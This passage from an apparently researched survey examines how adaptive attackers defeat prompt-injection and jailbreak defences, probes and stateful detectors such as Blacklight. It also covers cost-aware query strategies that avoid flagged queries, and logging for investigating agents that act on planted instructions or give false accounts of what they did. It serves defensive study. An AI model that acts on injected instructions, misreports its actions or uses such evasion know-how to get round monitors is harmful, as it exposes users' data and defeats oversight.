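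A second check that uses different information may not have the same weaknesses as the first. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. An attacker who can test inputs on both will look for ones that both miss, so the 1% figure no longer applies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining checks that work in different ways, and suggests using facts that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a document came from.

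### Twelve defences for language models

Eight years later, researchers were making the same mistake with language models. Most papers tested a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, which shows little about an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. They fall into four groups:

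- *Prompting.* Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers to the prompt to keep the model on its task or within its rules.
- *Training.* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors.
- *Secret knowledge.* Data Sentinel and MELON run an extra test that the attacker is not supposed to know about, and check whether the input changes the model's behaviour.

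The researchers used four attack methods and chose the ones they thought most likely to work on each defence. In the main method, a language model wrote a candidate injection, received feedback on how the defended system responded, and revised it, up to 800 times. The other methods were gradient attacks, reinforcement learning (which trains the attacking model to improve with each round) and a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

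Most of the original papers reported success rates near zero for attackers, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows results for the defences that the researchers combined with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that CaMeL's developers also used. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo.

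| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Honest tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
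| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the adaptive attack worked 75% of the time. PIGuard was the hardest filter to get past, but Gemini completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it.

The other defences did no better. The attack success rate was 96% against MetaSecAlign, 98% against RPO, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. These rates come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best.

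Spotlighting cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompting add no robustness. They expect an attacker with a larger budget to do much better against this model, but did not test this. They also let the search use each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may not be able to see.

The contest shows how much depends on the number of attempts. In the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But most individual attempts failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one in nine to one in 250. That is a great help if the attacker has only one chance. (MELON did not always help, and in some of the challenges with other defences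 people succeeded more often when the defence was on.)

An attacker who can practise on the same system may not need many queries. When the automated search against Gemini succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. The attacks on picture classifiers took thousands of queries.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they stop unsophisticated attackers. They did not test CaMeL or similar designs, which fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. Leaving these designs out seems reasonable, although five of the researchers also helped to develop CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adaptive tests for such designs and leaves open whether the designs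 would withstand them.

*AutoPI* (2026) reports that researchers still measure most success rates for prompt injection on a fixed set of attacks. Some newer tests are adaptive. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), for example, revises each failed attack on a web-browsing assistant based on the assistant's response.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though detection sounds easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

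In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at an honest input x, out to a distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. The distance could be, for example, the largest change to any pixel. Tramèr showed that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust out to ε/2. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

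1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has changed x into z, moving it by no more than ε/2. If the detector labels z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different input, x′, but

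distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust out to ε and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ is also correct.

Tramèr used this to check published claims. One detector, for example, had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between two pictures. If that were true, a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45 would be possible, but the best classifier known at the time reached only 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Most of their developers had tested them only on fixed attacks, and other researchers had already broken several.

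The theorem shows that robust detection out to ε is about as hard as robust classification out to ε/2, not that detection is impossible. People are evidence that robust classification is possible. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust out to ε/2 can be used to build a slow detector robust out to ε.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists, because Step 2 may have to search an enormous number of inputs, which is impractical for a neural network. Tramèr argues that such a detector should still surprise us, because nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust just by giving it more time to answer. This is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof.

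The theorem also does not cover every kind of attack. Its proof works only for measures of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker can change completely, lacks this property. The theorem is of little use for prompt injection, because the attacker does not need to stay close to an honest document. It applies only to detectors that judge the input alone, so it does not limit what an organisation can learn from the sender's identity or from a series of queries.

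### An order or an attack

A picture of a cat is a picture of a cat whoever sends it. An instruction may be legitimate from one person and an attack from another. Suppose the insurer's assistant comes across the sentence "Send the full claim file to the address below":

- The claims handler types it. This is an order.
- The handler's manager writes it in an email, and the handler has asked the assistant to do what the email says. This is also an order, if company rules allow it.
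- The manager's email is the same, but the handler has asked only for a summary. The assistant has no authority to send the file.
- A claimant hides it in an attachment. This is an attack.

If the same sentence appears in 99 legitimate messages and one attack, a detector that receives only that sentence must either flag all 100 messages or miss the attack, however well its developer trains it.

The usual definitions depend on more than the wording. The one in *AutoPI*, for example, depends on who wrote the text and on what the operator or the user intended. Knowing the author is not enough either. *The Devil is in the Context* points out that an attacker may work inside the organisation, and that the user's task and the organisation's rules limit even a trusted source's authority.

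Detectors that rely on wording tend to flag honest text that resembles an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a detector with an F1 score above 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. It blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts about security. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of these prompts. They chose the prompts to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary users would be lower, but a security team might well send such prompts every day.

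*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking what authority untrusted text can cause an assistant to use. Software can determine this without recognising the attack, as CaMeL does.

### A thousand false alarms for every attack

Even a good detector can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose an organisation's models receive 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. It would catch 9 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms (0.01 × 999,990), or about 1,100 for each attack caught.

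In general, if a share b of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share t of attacks and a share f of honest inputs, then

share of alarms that are real = (b × t) / [(b × t) + (1 − b) × f]

Here, only 0.09% of the alarms are real attacks. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alarm would need over 800 hours to find the nine attacks.

The same detector would look excellent in a laboratory test where half the inputs are attacks, because about 99% of its alarms would be real. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this kind of misleading result among the common pitfalls of security research, and recommends reporting what share of alarms are real and how much work the false alarms create.

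Catching more attacks barely helps. If the detector caught all ten, there would still be 1,000 false alarms for each. Reducing false alarms matters far more:

| Honest inputs flagged | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,111 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 111 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning systems for detecting intrusions still flagged around 1% of honest activity, and that only a rare exception got as low as 0.1%. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a test of a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected, which they later traced to the rarity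 of attacks. They preferred to have analysts sort through the alarms, because a stricter detector might have missed real attacks.

### Detectors in layers

A second detector that is slower and more accurate can check these alarms. If it also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of honest inputs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, about 100 false alarms and 8 attacks remain. This reduces the false alarms per attack from 1,100 to 12, but misses one more attack. In practice the mistakes are probably related, since both detectors could wrongly flag an honest email about prompt injection.

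Layers also save computing time. A language model takes about a second to check an input, so checking all 1,000,000 would take more than 11 days, while checking only the 10,000 that the first detector flagged would take less than three hours.

The best evidence for layered detectors comes from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, in which a first check that takes little compute screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger check. Both checks can assess an answer together with the question that prompted it. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the old one.

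Anthropic tested the new system for more than 1,700 hours with people who tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Because the testers could adapt their attacks, this is much stronger evidence than a fixed test would give. It does not prove that the system is safe, because an earlier version with two layers passed a similar test and experts outside the test programme then broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

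Several conditions made detection easier here. The forbidden subjects were narrow, so the classifiers did not have to work out who had authority to ask. They could also check the answer, which often revealed what a disguised question was about. Disguising questions also made the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs the model to reason well, whereas a prompt injection may succeed if the assistant just forwards one email.

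The definition of success also differed. A jailbreak had to work on all eight questions to count as a complete break, but a single successful injection can be enough to leak a customer's file. In the example above, even a flag rate of 0.05% would produce about 500 alarms, at most ten of them for actual attacks.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The cheap first check in Anthropic's system is a linear probe. While a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent what it has read. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a score:

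score = logistic(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the hidden states, and the weights w and the constant c come from training on labelled examples. The model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that researchers first used probes to study what models represent internally, and later used them as monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either alone, apparently because they detected different signs of harm.

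Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes for indirect prompt injection on six open models, using AgentDojo. They found that the usual test for such probes was badly flawed, because injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and to lengthen the document. A simple formula that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text, and nothing from the model, did almost as well on that test as the probes did. The probes were partly learning the same shortcut, much like the 2017 detector that relied on the black borders of digits.

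To correct this, the researchers added harmless examples that closely matched the attacks. Some were the same moment in the same conversation without the injection, and others had the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. For the median model, the table shows the share of each kind of text that the probes flagged. "Familiar" applications are ones the probes were trained on.

| Text | Familiar, usual training | Familiar, matched examples | New, usual training | New, matched examples |
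|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the matched examples removed most false alarms and barely reduced detection. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal text, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the assistant. In new applications, it raised few false alarms but missed many more attacks, and results varied between models. A company would therefore do best to train a probe on text from its own application, including harmless text that looks like an attack.

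Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks, and they cite research showing that an attacker who knows about a probe can search for inputs whose hidden states look harmless. Running a probe also requires access to the hidden states, so a company that rents a model has to rely on its provider. Anthropic already runs such probes across many of its products on the text that Claude reads through its tools.

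## What query logs and activity records can reveal

Query logs can often reveal the search for a harmful input, even when the input itself looks ordinary. An attacker using HopSkipJump sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which an honest customer rarely has reason to do. Anyone with the logs can look for this pattern, but the attacker may have run the search on another system, in which case the logs won't show it.

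### Where the evidence ends up

The table shows what the target model receives before the attacker sends the finished input.

| How the attacker prepares | What reaches the target model | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a purchased copy | Nothing | Nobody |
| Trains a substitute on public data | Nothing | Nobody |
| Trains a substitute on the target's answers | Hundreds or thousands of varied inputs, some of them flagged | Whoever runs the target |
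| Queries the target directly | Hundreds or thousands of near-copies, often half or more of them flagged | Whoever runs the target |
| Tests injections through a fine-tuning service, as in Fun-tuning | Nothing at the organisation's own deployment | The model provider |

In the first two cases, the only relevant entry in the organisation's log is the finished input, which the model has classified as harmless. The Cylance researchers, for example, could score every altered file on their own computer. An attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers leaves more entries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this training needs examples of both labels, so the target will flag some of the queries as harmful.

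Sometimes several companies each hold part of the evidence. Anyone who collected Proofpoint's scores through bounce messages would have left a run of emails to nonexistent addresses in the customer's mail log, and Proofpoint's systems would have scored the same emails. The customer could see that the addresses were wrong, and Proofpoint could see whether other customers were getting similar mail. An attacker who practises for an attack on a bank's assistant through a separate account with the model provider leaves records of that practice only with the provider, which may not know that the bank is the target.

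### How Blacklight matches queries

Stateful detection looks for attacks in patterns across many queries rather than in single inputs. Early systems examined each account separately and banned any that sent too many similar queries. This does little against an attacker with several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that took 328 queries. The attacker switched accounts after every ban, and the system answered all but six of the queries.

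Their own system, Blacklight, compares each new query with recent queries from all accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, an earlier version of the paper, describe three steps for pictures:

1. *Round.* Blacklight sorts colour values, which run from 0 to 255, into bands 50 wide. Values of 120 and 123 then count as the same, which hides many of the attacker's small changes.
2. *Fingerprint.* It lays all the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, or 50 for larger pictures. It turns each run into a hash and keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
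3. *Match.* It flags the picture if more than 25 of the 50 hashes also appear in the fingerprint of a single earlier picture.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20 consecutive values. Moving one value into a different band changes at most 20 of those runs. On average, this changes only about 0.3 of a hash (50 × 20 / 3,053) in the 50-hash fingerprint, so the new picture still matches the old one almost perfectly. Unrelated pictures share very few hashes. Blacklight also mixes a secret random value into the hashes, so an attacker can't work out which runs will end up in the fingerprint.

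Fingerprints make the comparison fast enough to be practical. Comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes on the researchers' server, but Blacklight can check a new picture against 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and the operator doesn't have to keep the pictures themselves.

In the 2020 version's tests of five attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. The table shows the ImageNet results for the attacks described earlier.

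| Attack | Average queries before detection | Share of attack queries detected | Median queries the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, using scores | 3 | 97.6% | 10,213 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, using labels only | 6 | 95.2% | Over 100,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |
| HopSkipJump | 7 | 98.3% | 12,625 |

In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues tested eight attacks and detected seven of them within two to nine queries, while the eighth, the Boundary Attack, took longer. When Blacklight rejected the queries it had flagged, none of the eight attacks succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying. Li and colleagues also showed that the method could work on text.

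Blacklight clears its stored fingerprints every day or so to save space, so an attacker could try stopping at each refusal and resuming after the next reset. The researchers calculated that even the fastest attack would take about three years to finish this way.

The reported false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. A false alarm does less harm here than in a system that bans accounts, because the user loses only one answer. But the researchers measured this rate on standard test collections, where most pictures differ from each other. A security camera, or a seller who photographs the same shoe from five angles, would produce many similar pictures for legitimate reasons.

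### Attackers who learn from refusals

Blacklight's refusals also help the attacker, who can compare refused and answered queries to learn something about how similar two queries can be without triggering a refusal. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used these refusals to adapt six existing attacks so that their queries stayed different enough to avoid detection but similar enough to make progress.

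Feng and colleagues tested four stateful detectors, including Blacklight and one for malware. Ordinary attacks had never beaten Blacklight in their tests. For every detector and dataset they tried, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The extra queries would have cost $1 to $18 at online services' prices. Some adapted attacks still did badly, such as the Boundary Attack, which beat Blacklight on only 38% of ImageNet pictures. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, and making the detectors stricter did not solve the problem.

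Later researchers found other ways past Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports a randomised attack that Blacklight never detected.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a detector that also looks at how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Scores for an honest series of camera pictures should move up and down without such a pattern. The detector first groups similar queries, then uses a statistical test to check whether each score depends on the ones before it. Because this test can clear honest queries, the first step can treat more queries as suspiciously similar.

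Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with 5,000 varied pictures and 2,000 stills from video cameras. These are the average results over five attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attacks detected | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, attacks detected | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
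| New detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false positives came from the camera stills. The new detector clearly did better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper defines the false-positive rate both as the share of legitimate queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are legitimate. Under the first definition, a rate of 6% would mean about 420 false alarms among the 7,000 legitimate pictures.

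The researchers had also shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would have removed any trend in the stills' scores. In a smaller test with stills in their original order, the new detector raised no false alarms. It needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run the second check. On average, it detected attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is slower than Blacklight but still early in an attack that takes thousands of queries.

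Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstood the method of Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues designed that method against detectors that look for similar queries, so the result is weaker evidence that Lee and colleagues' detector would catch an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores.

### The price of a flagged query

Even without stateful detection, a mail filter or a social network usually keeps track of who sends harmful material. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers have measured the cost of attacks badly, by counting all queries equally. A person can upload hundreds of holiday photos without consequences, but a few photos that the filter flags as pornographic may get the account suspended. The researchers therefore propose

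cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

Existing attacks do poorly by this measure. To bring an altered ImageNet image within a set distance of the original, HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries, of which 953 returned the label the attacker was trying to avoid. The Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries, and 3,843 of them returned that label.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. The fraudster looking for the insurer's secret limit between £0 and £1,024 used binary search, which takes ten claims. On average, about five of them are above the limit and go to a human reviewer, who may become suspicious. The fraudster could instead raise the claim by £32 at a time until one goes to review, then return to the last amount the insurer paid and go up by £1 at a time. This takes up to 63 claims, but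 at most two go to review.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the same principle to modify an attack called RayS. They tested both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The changes were visible, but the pictures were still recognisable. The table gives the median number of queries and hypothetical prices. These assume that each query costs 1 cent and that an account costs $14 to set up and lasts for seven flagged queries, so each flagged query costs an extra $2.

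| | Original attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Basic cost, at $0.01 per query | $2.25 | $3.11 |
| Extra cost, at $2 per flagged query | $344.00 | $158.00 |
| Total | $346.25 | $161.11 |

The modified attack makes 86 more queries but costs less than half as much, and it would still be cheaper if each flagged query cost only an extra cent. The researchers take their limit of seven violations from Meta's published rules, which impose a one-day restriction at that point. With that limit, they estimate that the original attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12. They also guess, from Facebook's and Twitter's rules, that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

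Avoiding flagged queries is not always worth the extra queries it takes. For attacks that keep the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures small, the versions with the fewest flagged queries took 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues did not consider stateful detection, and a system like Blacklight might well detect such a large number of similar queries. An organisation that watches for both flagged queries and large numbers of similar ones could force the attacker to choose which to hide.

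Counting flagged queries works best for an organisation that knows what its users should be sending. The company that sold the image detector could not treat flagged pictures as suspicious, because its customers bought the service to find them. A social network that uses the same detector can, because its users are not supposed to upload such pictures.

### When every action is permitted

Attacks through assistants may leave no unusual series of queries. When the insurer's assistant opens a claim file and emails it to someone, the file system records the claims handler's login and the mail server records a message from the handler's address. Because the assistant is approved software and the handler has permission to do both things, a security tool that looks for unknown programs or stolen passwords will find nothing, whether the handler asked for the email or a claimant planted the instruction.

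More detailed records can separate the two. The Nx attack, in which malware told developers' own coding assistants to search for secrets, is a simple case:

| Record | A developer's ordinary request | The Nx malware |
|---|---|---|
| Parent process (the program that started the assistant) | A terminal or code editor | A script in a newly installed package |
| Prompt | A question about the current project | A request to list files that might be worth stealing |
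| Tool calls | Opening and changing the project's files | Searching for files elsewhere on the computer |
| Destination of data | The project's usual repository | A new public repository |

The record needs to identify the specific destination. Both columns involve GitHub, so they would look the same in a record that contained only the website's name. EchoLeak similarly sent data through an approved Microsoft service, and the attacker's server appeared only in the full address.

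A planted instruction is harder to trace because the user started the assistant and typed an innocent prompt, so the investigator also needs to know what the assistant read. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that investigators must be able to trace which retrieved material influenced each action, since an instruction may pass through several steps before it leads to a harmful tool call. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the exact passages that entered the prompt. A list of everything the assistant could have searched would be much less useful. At the insurer, it might include every email the handler has ever received.

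Suppose the record contains text from a claimant's attachment, followed by a tool call that emails another customer's file to an address in that text. This is strong evidence of an injection, though the order of events alone would not prove that the text caused the email. Asking the assistant to explain itself is less reliable, since the injected instruction may also have told it to give a false explanation. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore describes a system in which separate software records the assistant's commands, tool calls and file changes. After the session, the system compares this record with the assistant's own account and scores how well they agree.

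*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests recording each tool call with its session, the assistant's plan, the permission the call used and the number of times the plan had changed since the user approved it. If the handler approved a plan to summarise one claim and the assistant then added a step to send an email, an investigator could find the change without reading the whole conversation.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes several clues in the files that OpenClaw, an AI agent, leaves behind. Scheduled tasks have their own history, so an investigator can find actions that did not follow a user's request. When one agent starts another, the second agent's transcript labels the first agent's instructions as coming from a "user", so an investigator who read only that transcript might blame an employee for something no person typed. If a tool call appears in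 the system's logs but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript.

Malware that runs with the employee's access may be able to alter or delete such files. An organisation can reduce this risk by promptly copying them to a system that the employee's account cannot change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the developer of an agent should build in the logging, including tool calls, results and the influence of retrieved information, and that the organisation using the agent should protect the logs from tampering and monitor them. Where several agents work together, the operator of the system that coordinates them should keep the records consistent, even across companies.

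### Privacy, storage and the cost of looking

The most useful records are also the most sensitive. A claims handler's prompts may contain medical reports and bank details, and an employee may have asked the assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager. Keeping all of this in one place creates a new target for intruders. It also lets the employer read conversations that staff may have thought were private.

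One compromise is to log an identifier for each passage the assistant read instead of copying the text. This saves space and avoids duplicating customer files, but the identifier is of little use if someone later deletes the original. A company could also keep the full text for a few weeks and only the identifiers after that, but it would then lose evidence of any attack it discovered later.

Storing the logs need not cost much. Suppose 5,000 employees each make 40 requests a day, and each request involves 20,000 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes of text. The company would collect 16 gigabytes a day, or about 4 terabytes over 250 working days, which would fit on a single disk.

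Reading the records is far more expensive. Those requests contain 4 billion tokens a day, so having a language model check them all would cost $4,000 a day at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of the security group Cisco Talos advises companies to capture prompts and responses so that they can reconstruct what happened, but warns that searching so much data for anything unusual takes a lot of tokens. A company can save money by using simple rules to choose which sessions to examine, such as those in which an installation script started the assistant.

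Decoys are easier to monitor because honest users have little reason to touch them. Biasini suggests watching parts of the internal network that nobody uses, where any scan would probably deserve investigation. Tracebit's fake passwords raise an alarm in the same way. Decoys can reveal an assistant that an attacker has sent to look for secrets, but they would miss one that forwards a file the user has already opened.

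## How often such attacks happen

Nobody has a reliable count of these attacks. Researchers have shown that many of them work and criminals have tried several, but there are very few public cases in which a criminal clearly harmed someone through an organisation's own model.

The evidence comes in four grades:

- *Laboratory result.* Researchers make the attack work on a system they set up themselves.
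- *Test on a live product.* Researchers make it work on a product or service that customers use.
- *Criminal attempt.* A real attacker tries it, but nobody has shown that the model did any harm.
- *Criminal success.* A real attacker harms someone through the model.

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) uses a similar scale for the techniques in ATLAS. It calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. "Realized" covers both attempts and successes, and most of the criminal cases below are attempts.

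| Grade | Case | Role of the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Spam filter and web bug, 2004 | Guide |
| Laboratory result | NeuralHash forced matches, 2021 | Guide |
| Laboratory result | Morris II email worm, 2024 | Author and executor |
| Live product | MetaMind, Amazon and Google classifiers, 2016 | Guide |
| Live product | Google Cloud Vision, 2018 | Guide |
| Live product | Cylance bypass, 2019 | Guide |
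| Live product | Proof Pudding, 2019 | Guide |
| Live product | Google Translate and Systran, 2020 | Guide |
| Live product | Phishing drafts by Copilot, 2024 | Author |
| Live product | Fun-tuning against Gemini, 2024 | Guide |
| Live product | EchoLeak, 2025 | Executor |
| Live product | Program planted in geopy, 2026 | Executor |
| Live product | 0DIN's setup script, 2026 | Executor |
| Criminal attempt | Skynet malware, 2025 | Executor |
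| Criminal attempt | Amazon Q extension, 2025 | Executor |
| Criminal attempt | Fake Booking.com invoice, 2025 | Executor |
| Criminal attempt | Scam advertisement with hidden text, 2025 | Executor |
| Criminal attempt | Scripts on Cloudflare's network, 2026 | Executor |
| Criminal attempt | macOS.Gaslight, 2026 | Executor |
| Criminal attempt | Mini Shai-Hulud, including Hades, 2026 | Executor |
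| Criminal success | Nx packages, 2025 | Executor |
| Criminal success | Meta's support assistant, 2026 | Executor |

Meta's assistant caused the damage directly, whereas an ordinary script caused most of the damage in the Nx attack. Mini Shai-Hulud also caused harm, but nobody has shown how much of it depended on a model.

Researchers were behind every case in which an attacker used the model to guide a search for adversarial examples. In all the criminal cases, the model carried out the attacker's instructions. Criminals may not bother to search for adversarial examples, but they may also be doing so undetected, since such searches are much harder to notice. Anyone can find and read a planted instruction later, while a file that an attacker has tuned on a purchased copy of the model may look ordinary.

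### What phishers did to a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They were checking a claim that people from industry had repeatedly made to them at a machine-learning security seminar in July 2022, that "real attackers guess".

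They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that classifies websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to natural changes of this kind, which its developers could not have predicted.

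They also examined a sample of 100 phishing pages that did seem evasive. The phishers had used tricks such as blurring, cropping or stretching the logo of the company they were imitating. *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (Anderson and Roundy, 2023) counts 11 tactics in use. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and some are decades old.

Crude guesses can be enough because a phisher needs only a few pages to get past the detector. If a crude trick worked on one page in 20, independently for each page, someone who put up 100 pages would get about five through and would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

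Attackers may also be unable to search carefully for an input that works. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. Because the system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, an attacker may get no usable feedback, or not even know that a model was involved.

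Their third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's method, because working time also costs money. Academic research mostly ignores such costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

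Simple approaches seem to work on language models as well. According to IT Brew, Cisco Talos examined real attackers' prompts in August 2026 and found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated tricks. But these attackers were using AI tools for their own purposes, so this is only indirect evidence about attacks on a victim's model.

### Attacks that nobody would see

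The phishing study's sample left out the most successful evasions. The experts saw only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, but a skilled attacker would keep altering a page until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that attackers don't compute gradients, and they call for forensic research on adversarial examples.

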